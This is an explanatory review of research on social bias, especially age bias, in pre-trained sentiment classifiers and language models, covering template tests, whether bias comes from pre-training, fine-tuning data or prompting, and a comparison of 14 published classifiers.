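To see how pre-training affects bias, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained three kinds of classifier on the same Amazon reviews, rated from 1 to 5. One was a support vector machine, which had no pre-training and learned a weight for each word. The others were a BERT model for each language and DistilBERT, a smaller model derived from BERT. The researchers had no comparable DistilBERT for Spanish.

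The team measured the mean score gap on the 1-to-5 scale. As a rough guide, its charts mark gaps of up to 0.12 points, or 3% of the scale. A model reaches 0.12 if its score drops by one point in 12 of every 100 pairs, or from 5 to 1 in three of every 100. The team calls this limit arbitrary and warns that smaller gaps may still be unacceptable.

The support vector machines had the largest gaps in every language, for both gender and race. Some of the gender gaps were against men. Pre-training seems to have reduced bias on average, as the team had thought it might. But the support vector machines were also much worse at the task, which may explain some of the difference in bias. Their F1 scores, a measure of accuracy, ranged from 0.38 to 0.53, against 0.56 to 0.65 for BERT.

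### Reading a confusion matrix of paired scores

The mean gap doesn't show whether a model makes many small changes or a few extreme ones, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues used confusion matrices. A confusion matrix usually compares a model's labels with the correct ones, but here it compares the model's two scores for each pair of sentences. Each row is a score for one version of the sentence, each column is a score for the other, and each cell counts the pairs with that combination.

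This invented example has 100 pairs that differ in age:

| Young version ↓, old version → | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 3 | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 5 | 14 | 1 | 0 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 1 |
| **5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 18 |

Pairs on the diagonal from top left to bottom right got the same score for both versions. The old version scored lower in pairs below the diagonal and higher in pairs above it. It scored one point lower in 14 of the 100 pairs and one point higher in two, so the mean gap is (14 − 2) / 100 = 0.12 and the flip rate is 16%.

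A second model could have 97 pairs on the diagonal and three in the bottom left corner, where a score of 5 becomes a 1. Its mean gap is also 0.12, or (3 × 4) / 100, but its flip rate is only 3%. The two models distort a shop's average rating equally, but the second is worse if the shop investigates every one-star review, because it scores praise as a complaint.

The real support vector machines resembled the second model. The Japanese one trained on reviews often changed its prediction from neutral to very negative when the sentence mentioned a racial minority. The German one changed its prediction from very positive to very negative. The BERT models' predictions changed in more varied ways, mostly by smaller amounts.

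In a support vector machine, as in Díaz and colleagues' bag-of-words classifier, swapping one word shifts each label's score by the same amount in every sentence. This probably explains why the same label tends to flip repeatedly. In BERT, a word's effect depends on the words around it.

The German matrix also qualifies the finding that pre-trained models are less biased. The BERT model's mean gap was smaller partly because it had more pairs above the diagonal, where the minority version scored higher, and these errors offset some of the errors in the opposite direction.

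### Multilingual models and the count of 1,525

A developer with no labelled Japanese reviews can fine-tune a multilingual pre-trained model on English reviews and then use it on Japanese text. This is called zero-shot cross-lingual transfer. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) used the same test sentences to compare models built this way with BERT models pre-trained and fine-tuned in a single language.

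The team released 1,525 models, but most are versions saved during training, and the analysis uses only the finished ones. Based on the description of the set-up, these form about 16 classifiers, each taking the majority vote of five training runs. The team needed the vote because bias varied substantially between runs that differed only in their random starting values, while accuracy on reviews stayed stable. An audit of one model may therefore not hold for a retrained copy, even if the copy is trained on the same data.

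Cross-lingual transfer usually increased bias. To find out why, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues also fine-tuned the multilingual model on reviews in the target language. The increase came from multilingual pre-training if this version was already more biased than the single-language BERT, and from the English reviews if the bias appeared only after fine-tuning on English. Multilingual pre-training caused most of the increases, but the English reviews caused the change for gender in Chinese and for migrant status in Spanish.

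No model in any language showed a racial gap that disfavored the majority group. The racial gap grew most in German, because the multilingual model gave many sentences about minorities the lowest possible score. For gender, multilingual models were more biased than single-language ones in English, Chinese and Japanese, and less biased in Spanish and German. The team had predicted this difference because Spanish and German grammar marks gender much more heavily. The lower gender bias in Spanish and German is an exception to the paper's general statement that transfer leaves bias equal or greater.

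Distilled models, which are smaller models made by compressing larger ones, had less racial bias under cross-lingual transfer and lost only about one point of F1 (on a scale of 100). But their gender bias was often worse under transfer, so developers can't count on compression to reduce bias.

Results in one language do not reliably predict results in another. In *Mapping the Multilingual Margins*, Câmara, Taneja and colleagues (2022) built four more versions of the corpus in English, Spanish and Arabic, and tested race or ethnicity, gender and combinations of the two, but not age. An English BERT model rated sentences with Arab names as more fearful than those with Anglo names, while an Arabic one rated them as less fearful, though both rated them as sadder. The team kept the pre-trained weights fixed and trained a small network on top, so these were not fine-tuned models in the usual sense.

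### Age as something to hold constant

All these tests aim to keep age differences out of the comparison. The rule that "boy" may become "girl" but not "woman" prevents an age difference from being mistaken for a gender difference. The original corpus follows it too, pairing "this girl" with "this boy" and "this woman" with "this man". Kiritchenko and Mohammad's list of planned extensions included countries, professions, fields of study and further races and genders, but not age.

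Their data would still allow a limited age test. Comparing "this girl" with "this woman" and "this boy" with "this man" in all 144 sentences would give 288 pairs per submission. This would compare children with adults, but nothing in the corpus refers to someone as old, and its list of relatives omits grandparents.

The templates also depend on age staying fixed. Two of them are "___ has two children" and "___ goes to the school in our neighborhood". "This girl has two children" and "This boy has two children" are both surprising, so the surprise largely cancels out in a gender test, but it wouldn't in an age test that compared "this girl" with "this woman". An age test needs new templates that are equally natural at every age it covers.

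Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues mostly avoided first names, partly because a name indicates period of birth as well as race, gender and class. In the English corpus, "Nancy" and "Roger" probably suggest older people than "Lakisha" and "Tanisha" do. If a system gives lower scores to older-sounding names, it will lower the European American scores and hide part of the racial gap. Câmara and colleagues reduced this problem in their comparison of Latino and Anglo names by taking both sets from babies born in the United States in the 1990s.

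### Template sets that include age

Later researchers added age words to templates, but mostly for purposes other than testing sentiment classifiers. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2022), in *I'm sorry to hear that*, combined nearly 600 descriptions of people, in 13 categories including age, with 26 templates to make about 460,000 sentences. They used these to test text-generating models and a classifier of offensive language. *Multilingual Holistic Bias* (2023) translated a selection of the descriptions, including "teenage", "50-year-old" and "octogenarian". One of its three templates is about children, so the researchers had to remove by hand the descriptions that make no sense for a child.

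In *Bias Against 93 Stigmatized Groups in Masked Language Models*, Mei, Fereidooni and Caliskan (2023) tested four published fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, including Hugging Face's SST-2 model. The classifiers labelled sentences such as "They are people who have ___", completed with 93 stigmatised conditions, including old age, and 29 comparison conditions, including "young". More than half of the labels were negative for 69 of the 93 stigmatised conditions and for 3 of the 29 comparison conditions.

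The main results pool old age with conditions as different as lung cancer and being a sex offender, so they don't show how the classifiers treated old age. Most conditions also had only two test sentences. All four classifiers labelled the sentences about Caucasian people negative, which suggests such bare sentences can produce odd results for almost any group.

The most direct test of age comes from Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*. They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, a pre-trained model similar to BERT, on the valence data from the same 2018 competition, one with two labels and one with three. For age, they compared young, adult and old people in 60 templates, split equally among positive, neutral and negative.

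For each template, they averaged the probability of "positive" over the terms for each age group. They then used the Friedman test, which ranks the three groups within each template and checks whether the ranks differ more than chance would explain. The p-value for age was 0.049 with two labels and 0.00000005 with three. The two-label result is weak evidence because they ran 16 tests across different attributes and models, and a Bonferroni correction would require a value below about 0.003. The three-label result is far below that threshold, so at least one pre-trained sentiment classifier responded systematically to age words.

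A p-value doesn't measure the size of a bias, as Czarnowska and colleagues themselves stress. It can, however, give a rough idea of how consistent the ranking was. With three groups, the test statistic is approximately χ² = −2 ln p, and dividing it by its maximum gives a measure called Kendall's W:

W = χ² / (n × (3 − 1)), with n = 60 templates

W is 0 if the templates show no common ranking of the groups and 1 if the ranking is the same in every template. The published p-values imply a W of about 0.05 for the two-label model and 0.28 for the three-label model, so even in the three-label model the ranking varied considerably between templates.

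Czarnowska and colleagues left out the results for individual age groups to save space, so the paper doesn't show whether the model scored old or young people lower. Which group scores lower might also depend on the templates, since rewording them can change a result. More recently, Kardkovács and colleagues had language models write the sentences for their age pairs.

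## Whether bias comes from pre-training, fine-tuning data or the prompt

Template tests can show that a fine-tuned model scores two groups differently, but not where it learned to. The source matters because it determines who can fix the problem. If the bias comes from pre-training, the few organisations that pre-train large models could correct it once for everyone who builds on those models. If it comes from the fine-tuning data, each developer has to deal with it separately.

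*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) gave the name **bias transfer hypothesis** to the idea that stereotypes and other biased associations in a pre-trained model carry over into the fine-tuned model and cause harm in its task. A weaker version holds only that the pre-trained model mostly determines the harm. Upstream bias is bias measured in a model before anyone adapts it to a task, and downstream bias is bias in the adapted model's performance on that task.

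### Changing one stage at a time

A correlation between upstream and downstream bias can't show where the bias comes from, because web text and labelled data contain the same prejudices. Steed and colleagues therefore altered either the pre-trained model or the fine-tuning data and checked whether the downstream bias changed. They used RoBERTa and two tasks, neither of which was sentiment analysis.

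The first task was to predict a person's occupation from an online biography. The data held over 400,000 biographies in 28 occupations, with the pronouns removed but clues such as "mother" left in. For each occupation, the downstream bias was a ratio:

downstream bias = share of she/her biographies classified correctly / share of he/him biographies classified correctly

To measure upstream bias, the team compared the probabilities that the pre-trained model assigned to "she" and "he" in sentences like "___ is a nurse", adjusting for how common each pronoun is overall.

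The second task was to label comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages as toxic or harmless. Downstream bias was how often the fine-tuned model labeled harmless comments containing an identity term as toxic, relative to how often it did so for all harmless comments. The printed formula describes the opposite error, presumably by mistake. For upstream bias, the pre-trained model completed sentences about, for example, a Muslim friend, and a sentiment classifier scored the 20 most likely words for negativity. Steed and colleagues say their 50 identity terms cover gender, race, ethnicity, sexuality and religion, and they discuss no results for age.

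They altered the pre-trained model in three ways. They replaced it with a network of random weights that had no pre-training, added random noise to its word vectors, or applied a published debiasing method. That method finds the directions in which the vectors encode gender and subtracts them:

new vector = old vector − γ × (the part of the old vector that lies along those directions)

Setting γ = 1 removes the gendered part. The team went up to γ = 50, which reverses that part and makes it 49 times as large.

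None of this changed the occupation results much. The team compared each altered model with the original by correlating their downstream biases across the 28 occupations. A correlation near 1 means the same occupations came out best and worst for women in both models. The correlation was 0.96 with debiasing at γ = 50 and 0.93 with no pre-training. At every level of debiasing the team tried, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a he/him biography as from a she/her one. Since a network that had never seen general text showed nearly the same pattern, the biographies alone must be enough to produce it.

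Upstream changes had more effect in the toxicity task. Without pre-training, the correlation with the original fell to 0.64 and the typical bias shrank modestly, although the largest biases, such as the one against "gay", did not. However, the network without pre-training classified only 67.4% of comments correctly, compared with 94.3% for the pre-trained one, so some of the change may reflect a worse classifier.

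### Removing identity terms from the fine-tuning data

Steed and colleagues also altered the fine-tuning data. In the occupation task, they removed biographies until each occupation had as many she/her biographies as he/him ones. The pattern of bias barely changed (correlation 0.94), probably because the remaining biographies still described men and women in different words.

In the toxicity task, they deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term. Díaz and colleagues had nearly closed the gap between "old" and "young" in a bag-of-words classifier by a similar deletion, which left open whether it would work on a pre-trained model. These are the correlations with the original model's biases:

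| | All comments kept | Comments with identity terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| **Pre-trained** | 1 (the original model) | 0.93 |
| **Not pre-trained** | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The pattern disappears only when the model has neither pre-training nor labelled examples that contain the terms. Pre-training can produce it even when no labelled example contains them, and labelled examples can produce much of it without pre-training. Steed and colleagues' classifier labelled the one-word text "gay" as toxic, and they suggest that RoBERTa had learned from the web that people often use the word as an insult. Deleting every review that mentions "elderly" may therefore fail to remove the pattern for that word.

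The table also fits poorly with the paper's main claim that fine-tuning data matter more than pre-training. Deleting the labelled examples changed the pattern less than removing pre-training did, though the comparison is uneven because the network without pre-training had poor accuracy.

A more thorough deletion may work better. Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, repeated the experiments with BERT and got mostly the same results, including that rebalancing failed. They then searched BERT's vectors for words close to "he" and "she", and removed the 75 closest that were common in the biographies. Bias in the pre-trained model fell for every occupation. A similar list for age would probably include "retired", "grandchildren" and "pension", which a sentiment model may need in order to understand a review.

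### How much each source explains

Steed and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate the separate contributions of the two sources:

log(downstream bias) = β₀ + β₁ × upstream bias + β₂ × bias in the fine-tuning data + controls

For occupations, the bias in the fine-tuning data is the share of an occupation's biographies that use she/her. For toxicity, it is the share of a term's mentions that annotators labelled toxic. If upstream bias drives downstream bias, β₁ should be large.

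| Task and models | β₁, upstream bias | β₂, fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation, original model | −0.068 | 0.485 |
| Occupation, all pre-trained versions | −0.018 | 0.633 |
| Toxicity, original model | 0.591 | 0.650 |
| Toxicity, all pre-trained versions | 0.376 | 0.626 |

In the occupation task, upstream bias alone explains 3% of the variation in the original model's downstream bias. Adding the share of she/her biographies raises that to 50%, and the effect of upstream bias becomes slightly negative.

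The toxicity result is much less clear than Steed and colleagues suggest. They write that the fine-tuning data have a much larger effect, but they base this on the pooled figures in the last row, which include models whose word vectors they had filled with noise. In the original model the two coefficients are 0.591 and 0.650, with standard errors of 0.107 and 0.068, so they are statistically indistinguishable. The fine-tuning data also do not account for the link with upstream bias, because β₁ stays at about 0.57 whether or not the regression includes them. With a second measure of upstream bias, β₁ drops to 0.292 and is no longer significant, so the estimate depends heavily on the measure.

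Of the two tasks, toxicity classification is more like sentiment analysis, since both kinds of classifier judge how negative a text is and may react to an identity term. The evidence that pre-training hardly matters is therefore strongest for the other task, which is less like sentiment analysis.

### Upstream mitigation that carried over

In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2021) found that reducing bias in an upstream model can also reduce bias after further fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset with a penalty for relying on identity terms. They then replaced the classification layer and fine-tuned the model on another dataset without a penalty.

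In one experiment, the final task was to detect hate speech on the social network Gab. Bias was scored by how far the false-alarm rates for 25 group terms departed from the overall rate across 77,000 template sentences, so a lower score is better. A model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 20.0, while one that had first been through the penalised round, on posts from a white supremacist forum, scored 12.2.

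But a model that went through the same first round without the penalty scored 14.0. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came from the extra training on a related task, and the remaining 1.8 points are within the variation between runs. The penalty seems to have helped more on real news sentences that mention the groups. The model correctly classified 75.3% of them as harmless with the penalty in the first round and 66.7% without it, though these figures also varied a lot. Applying the penalty directly to the Gab task worked far better on the template sentences, with a score of 4.2.

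When the final task was to work out whom a pronoun refers to, however, the model with upstream mitigation was more biased than one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. Attempts to reduce several biases in a single upstream model gave mixed results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) cites Jin and colleagues for the claim that upstream mitigation "is known to reduce bias transfer", which overstates these results.

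Jin and colleagues' findings conflict less with Steed and colleagues' than the titles suggest. The debiasing method that failed in the occupation task edits the model's vectors, whereas Jin and colleagues trained the whole network on labelled examples, which is already a form of fine-tuning. The network's reliance on identity terms stayed low during the second round of fine-tuning. Steed and colleagues consider the two sets of results compatible because in both cases fine-tuning partly overwrites what the model learned in pre-training. Neither team tested sentiment or reported on age.

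### Nineteen Bengali datasets and two base models

Das, Guha and Semaan (2025) made the widest comparison of fine-tuning data for sentiment models in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* They fine-tuned two pre-trained models on each of 19 Bengali sentiment datasets, which gave 38 classifiers. The two models were multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, and BanglaBERT, which was pre-trained specifically for Bengali.

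The team tested for gender, religion and nationality bias, but not age bias, using more than 50,000 counterfactual pairs taken mostly from existing texts. Other test sentences signalled identity only through word choice. One classifier gave "Water is an important element of the environment" a positive score of 0.98 when the sentence used the word for water common among Bangladeshis, and 0.11 when it used the word common among Indian Bengalis.

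Of the 38 classifiers, 23 scored sentences about men higher and nine scored sentences about women higher. On religion, 23 favoured Muslims and nine favoured Hindus. On nationality, 19 favoured Bangladeshis and ten favoured Indians. These counts include any statistically significant difference, so they don't show how large the biases were. Far fewer classifiers showed a clear difference in the labels themselves: nine for gender, 12 for religion and nine for nationality.

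With the base model held constant, changing the dataset often reversed the direction of the bias, so the fine-tuning run clearly matters. If the dataset alone set the direction, however, both base models should lean the same way after training on it. The published lists allow a count:

| | Both lean the same way | They lean opposite ways | At least one has no clear lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 9 datasets | 4 | 6 |
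| Religion | 9 datasets | 4 | 6 |
| Nationality | 7 datasets | 4 | 8 |

In the 37 cases where both models had a clear lean, they agreed 25 times. That is barely more than the 22 or so agreements expected if the shared dataset had no influence, because most classifiers favoured men, Muslims and Bangladeshis. Knowing how a dataset affected one base model therefore helps little in predicting its effect on the other.

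Das and colleagues conclude that bias arises from the combination of model and data. But they trained each combination only once, so some of the reversals could be due to the variation between training runs that Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues observed. Separating the two explanations would require repeated runs.

The team also surveyed the datasets' creators and found no significant link between the creators' gender, religion or nationality and the direction of bias. The survey had answers for only 12 datasets, mostly from Muslim Bangladeshi men, so it could hardly have detected such a link.

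### Prompting and the correlation of 0.98 for age

Prompting adds no training data that could overwrite what a model has learned, so one would expect upstream bias to survive more fully than it does in fine-tuning. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama, Falcon and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They measured each model's bias when the model continued a text and when it answered a multiple-choice question about the text.

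For gender, they used sentences with a pronoun that could refer to either of two workers, such as a nurse and a carpenter. They measured the bias for an occupation as the difference between how often the model chose it when the pronoun was male and when it was female. Across 40 occupations, the biases before and after prompting correlated at 0.94 or higher in every model.

The age result comes from Llama 3 8B alone, in a question-answering test. The correlation was 0.98 when the prompt contained only the question and 1.00 when it also contained three worked examples. Sivakumar and colleagues describe this as strong bias transfer but say they make no claim about cause.

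A high correlation shows that the pattern of bias survives, but the size of the bias can still change. If prompting cut every occupation's bias to a tenth, the correlation would be exactly 1, because the occupations would keep their order and relative spacing. Similarly, Llama 3 70B's average gender bias fell from 22.0% to 9.9% under prompting, while the correlation was 0.94.

For age, the correlation is even less informative, because it covers only two groups, "old" and "non-old", with five runs each. Suppose a score of 0.5 means no bias, and the model starts at 0.60 for old people and 0.40 for others. If prompting moves these scores to 0.51 and 0.49, the bias has nearly vanished, but the correlation between the two pairs of scores is still 1. Any two points lie on a straight line, so as long as the groups keep their order, only random variation between runs can lower the correlation below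 1. The 0.98 therefore shows that the same age group came out worse before and after prompting. The published age results give accuracy and correlations, but not the size of the bias.

The wording of a prompt can also change the bias. When Sivakumar and colleagues put statements that reverse the usual stereotypes before each question, such as the claim that all flutists are men, the correlation for gender in Llama 3 8B went from 0.98 to −0.62. The average bias fell from 27.8% to 18.1%, but much of the remaining bias was in the opposite direction. Other prompts that asked the model to avoid stereotypes had little effect on the correlation. For age, none of the debiasing prompts tested brought the correlation below 0.97.

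### Tuned models beside their untuned bases

Giving a tuned model and its base the same test shows more directly what fine-tuning adds. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) did this in November 2026 for decision models, a new kind of system that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. They tested three sizes of the base model Qwen3.5 and several tuned versions of them.

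One of its tests, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), has questions about people where the text doesn't give the answer, so the right response is "can't tell". A score of 0 means no lean, and +100 means the model always picks the stereotyped answer. On questions about rich and poor people, tuning lowered the score from 20.3 to 4.9 for the smallest base model and from 10.9 to 7.9 for the middle one. The largest base model, with its reasoning step switched off, scored 1.1. One tuned version of it, Nimble-9B, scored 1.5, and another, Clef-flash, scored 42.0.

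Two models built on the same base can thus have very different bias scores. Part of the difference comes from how often each model responds "can't tell", which counts as no bias. Across all categories, Nimble-9B gave that response to 92% of the unanswerable questions and Clef-flash to 40%. Dividing each score by the share of questions the model did answer gives very roughly 19 and 70, a smaller but still considerable difference. The two models also received the questions in different formats, which may have contributed.

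Mozo Quesada and colleagues also report that the tuned model in the largest family inherited one bias from its base model, while in the middle family tuning introduced it. They found this with a different test, in which models judged whether people in 3,000 moral dilemmas had done the right thing. The score compares a model's agreement with richer and poorer annotators, and is negative when the model agrees more with the poorer ones. The largest base model scored −0.087 and its tuned version −0.090.

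The claim that the bias was inherited is weak, however, because the base model answered that the person was justified in only 1.6% of the dilemmas. According to the paper's figures, a program that always answered "wrong" would agree with 55.0% of the richer annotators' labels and 64.1% of the poorer ones', for a score of −0.091. The base model's apparent bias toward poorer annotators is what giving nearly the same answer every time would produce.

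The age results show that bias can be present before task-specific tuning. The untuned middle-sized Qwen model scored 27.5 on the BBQ age questions, its highest score in any category. A tuned model called Clef scored 52.1, but the team did not test its base model, so the results don't show how much of that score came from pre-training and how much from tuning.

### Why the studies disagree, and what applies to age

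Steed and colleagues compared the probability of a pronoun upstream with classification accuracy downstream, and measures this different can correlate weakly even if a bias carries over in full. Sivakumar and colleagues avoided that problem by using the same measure at both stages. But they compared two very similar tasks performed by the same unchanged network, so a high correlation is unsurprising.

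The method of adaptation probably matters too, since fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting does not. The role of architecture is harder to judge because the studies also differ in model size and adaptation method. Steed and colleagues fine-tuned a small model that fills in hidden words, while Sivakumar and colleagues prompted much larger models that predict the next word. Sivakumar and colleagues mention an earlier fine-tuning study that covered both architectures and found no transfer, which suggests that architecture alone doesn't account for the disagreement.

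The amount of fine-tuning data may also affect whether bias from pre-training persists. *From Global to Local* (2025), a study of models that link images and text, describes earlier work in which bias from pre-training affected vision models only when the fine-tuning data were scarce or biased. If the same holds for text, age bias from pre-training is likely to persist, because many sentiment datasets contain few examples that mention older people.

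None of the studies of pre-trained models described here tests age in a sentiment task:

| Study | How the models were adapted | Sentiment task? | Age result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steed and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No | No |
| Baksi and colleagues | Fine-tuning | No | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Two rounds of fine-tuning | No | No |
| Das and colleagues | Fine-tuning | Yes | No |
| Sivakumar and colleagues | Prompting | No | Yes |
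| Mozo Quesada and colleagues | Fine-tuning, compared with prompted bases | No | Yes |

Díaz and colleagues' retraining experiment covers both age and sentiment, but its classifier was not pre-trained. Czarnowska and colleagues found that a fine-tuned sentiment model responded to age words, but they did not trace the cause.

The missing experiment would take fairly little computing time. A researcher could fine-tune a sentiment model with and without pre-training, and with and without the reviews that mention age, then test all four versions on the same age pairs. Steed and colleagues needed four to six hours on one graphics processor to fine-tune each of their models. At that rate, five runs of each version would take about 100 hours.

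## Fourteen published models tested with machine-written sentences

Studies by Czarnowska and colleagues and by Mei and colleagues together tested six fine-tuned sentiment classifiers on words for age. In 2025, Kardkovács and colleagues tested 14. They chose the models from Hugging Face's public collection by number of downloads. They ran each one without further training, so the results apply to the same files that developers install. A language model wrote the test sentences from a set of prompts called BTC-SAM.

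### From a stereotype to a test case

A tester using BTC-SAM enters a type of bias, the groups to compare and the number of topics to generate. A language model, GPT-3.5 for the main test set, then proposes the topics and a stereotype of each group for each topic. Its instructions include a few worked examples, such as driving for gender, with "skillful" for men and "uncertain" for women. None of the examples concerns age, so GPT-3.5 had no guidance on stereotypes of teenagers, middle-aged people and the elderly.

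The language model is next prompted to write short sentences that put a member of one group in a situation matching the stereotype. It is then prompted to rewrite each sentence for the other groups without changing anything else. Each sentence and its rewritten versions make up one test case. If a sentence never mentions its intended group, such as one about a confident CEO who was meant to be a man, the rewritten version is identical and the program discards the case.

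Three more prompts add variety. One produces four new versions of each sentence, two with synonyms and two with the opposite sentiment. The team added the opposite-sentiment versions because 78% to 93% of the original sentences were positive. Another rearranges the grammar and adds context, and the last produces new sentences about the same group on other topics. All the new sentences also go through the group swap.

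The main test set has 5,898 cases covering seven types of bias. Of these, 928 use the original sentences and 4,448 use rewordings of them, so the set provides much less independent evidence than 5,898 unrelated cases would.

Rewording exposed failures that the original sentences missed. On average, a model failed about 118 of the original cases. It also failed 51 cases with changed words and 8 with changed grammar after passing the original versions. For example, one emotion classifier labeled a sentence about a couple dancing at a concert "joy", whether the couple was middle-aged or teenage. When the reworded sentence described a "duo" who "swayed and hummed", the classifier labeled the middle-aged version "admiration" and the teenage version "joy". Any rewording would produce some extra failures, because a score gap just under the limit in one sentence will be just over it in some paraphrase.

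The team removed invalid cases in two stages. Automatic checks and a screen for unnatural sentences removed 1,279, and two of the researchers then read the rest and removed 635 more. (The paper gives the total as 2,248, which is 334 more than the sum of those numbers.) The most common fault, in about 16% of cases, was a rewrite that was identical to the original or contained invented facts, such as a Muslim "Friday school" to match a Christian Sunday school. Words with several meanings made fewer than 1% of cases invalid. For example, a request for sentences about "straight" people produced one about a boy who went straight to the basketball court. The team also lists "elderly" as a word that can be misread this way.

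### Age results for 14 models

A model fails a case if it gives any two versions different labels or scores more than 0.2 apart; a lower limit would produce more failures. Kardkovács and colleagues also ran the models on older test sets, two of which cover age. CrowS-Pairs contains sentence pairs written by crowd workers, and BiasTestGPT contains sentences that ChatGPT wrote around given pairs of terms. The table shows the share of age cases that each model failed.

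| Model | Labels | CrowS-Pairs | BiasTestGPT | BTC-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter RoBERTa | 3 | 8.1% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| FinTwitBERT | 3 | 26.4% | 15.9% | 5.5% |
| Multilingual DistilBERT | 3 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| DistilBERT SST-2 | 2 | 5.8% | 1.1% | 6.0% |
| RoBERTa GoEmotions | 28 emotions | 16.1% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| FinBERT | 3 | 3.5% | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| GPT-2 SST-2 | 2 | 11.5% | 6.1% | 9.6% |
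| RoBERTuito | 3 | 8.1% | 5.3% | 10.3% |
| FinBERT-tone | 3 | 4.6% | 7.7% | 11.0% |
| BERTweet | 3 | 6.9% | 3.2% | 11.2% |
| Multilingual BERT for reviews | 5 star ratings | 20.7% | 9.5% | 15.1% |
| DistilBERT GoEmotions | 28 emotions | 16.1% | 9.8% | 19.3% |
| DistilRoBERTa emotion | 7 emotions | 27.6% | 8.7% | 19.5% |
| Dejan sentiment | – | 24.1% | 12.7% | 23.2% |
| **Average** | | 13.2% | 7.0% | 11.0% |

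On BTC-SAM, the average model failed about one in nine age cases, and the worst failed ten times as many as the best. Three small general-purpose language models, prompted to give a sentiment label, failed between 4.4% and 10.2% of cases.

A model with a low failure rate for age can still have high rates for other types of bias. Twitter RoBERTa had the lowest failure rate for age, at 2.3%, but failed 27.5% of the disability cases and 29.7% of the nationality cases.

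### Where age ranks among seven types of bias

Age has one of the lower average failure rates, well below those for disability and religion. But the rates aren't directly comparable, because a single mismatch between versions fails a case, and the number of versions differs by type of bias. Gender cases compare two versions, age cases three, and nationality and race cases five.

A rough correction is to estimate the share of pairs that differ. Suppose that in every failed case one version is the odd one out and the rest agree. With k versions there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the odd one differs from the other k − 1, so the share of differing pairs in a failed case is

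(k − 1) / (k(k − 1)/2) = 2/k

For age this gives 11.0% × 2/3 = 7.3%.

| Type of bias | Versions | Cases failed | Estimated share of pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability | 4 | 20.5% | 10.3% |
| Sexual orientation | 4 | 17.2% | 8.6% |
| Religion | 4 | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Nationality | 5 | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Race | 5 | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Age | 3 | 11.0% | 7.3% |
| Gender | 2 | 5.8% | 5.8% |

The correction moves age from sixth place to fourth. The real order could still differ, because some failed cases will have more than one odd version. But these results don't support calling age the largest bias in these models.

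The paper reports 5.8% for gender, but the 14 individual results it prints for gender average 11.2%. That is exactly the average it reports for race, and the same table has no BTC-SAM results for race, so the race results were probably put in the gender row by mistake. If so, the 5.8% is correct, but the gender results for individual models are missing.

Some of the disability failures are also doubtful. In one sample case, an autistic woman talks easily with a sign-language interpreter, and the other version replaces her with a woman who uses a wheelchair. Neither version makes much sense, since the sentence fits someone who is deaf. Disability may have the highest failure rate partly because its terms are so hard to swap.

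### FinTwitBERT on three test sets

Kardkovács and colleagues write that the test sets broadly agree on which models are more prone to bias. For age, the agreement is modest, with a rank correlation of 0.52 between BTC-SAM and BiasTestGPT and 0.39 between BTC-SAM and CrowS-Pairs. Rank correlation is 1 when two test sets put the models in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated.

Much of the disagreement comes from FinTwitBERT, a classifier for tweets about financial markets. It has the second-highest failure rate on CrowS-Pairs, the highest on BiasTestGPT and the second-lowest on BTC-SAM (tied with another model). Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The CrowS-Pairs percentages are consistent with a set of 87 age pairs, so FinTwitBERT's 26.4% means 23 failures, whereas a rate of 5.5% would mean about five. A developer who ran only BTC-SAM would have counted FinTwitBERT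 among the safest models for age.

The paper doesn't explain the drop. A model trained on market tweets may label most of BTC-SAM's domestic scenes neutral whoever is in them, and so rarely fail the test. RoBERTuito is even further from its usual text, because it was built for Spanish social media and the test sentences are in English. Its 10.3% is therefore weak evidence of how it treats older people in Spanish.

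### More labels, more chances to fail

The emotion classifier that switched between "admiration" and "joy" failed its case, although both labels are positive. A model with three labels would probably have labeled both versions positive and passed. Many labels also spread the probability more thinly. If the top two labels have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.28, a slight change in the sentence can reverse their order.

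The results fit this. On BTC-SAM, the nine models with two or three labels failed 7.7% of the age cases on average, and the four models with five or more labels failed 15.3%. The corresponding averages were 9.0% and 20.1% on CrowS-Pairs, and 5.7% and 8.5% on BiasTestGPT. The Dejan model is in neither group because the paper identifies it only by a web address.

The number of labels can't fully explain the failure rates, though, because the two GoEmotions models use the same 28 labels, yet one failed 7.3% of the cases and the other 19.3%. An auditor could compare models fairly by grouping each model's labels into positive, neutral and negative before counting failures. This would also better suit a shop that only wants to know whether a comment is favourable.

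### Failures without a direction

A model fails a BTC-SAM case regardless of which version gets the lower score. A model that always favoured the elderly could therefore have the same failure rate as one that always penalised them, so the 11% figure does not show that these models score older people lower.

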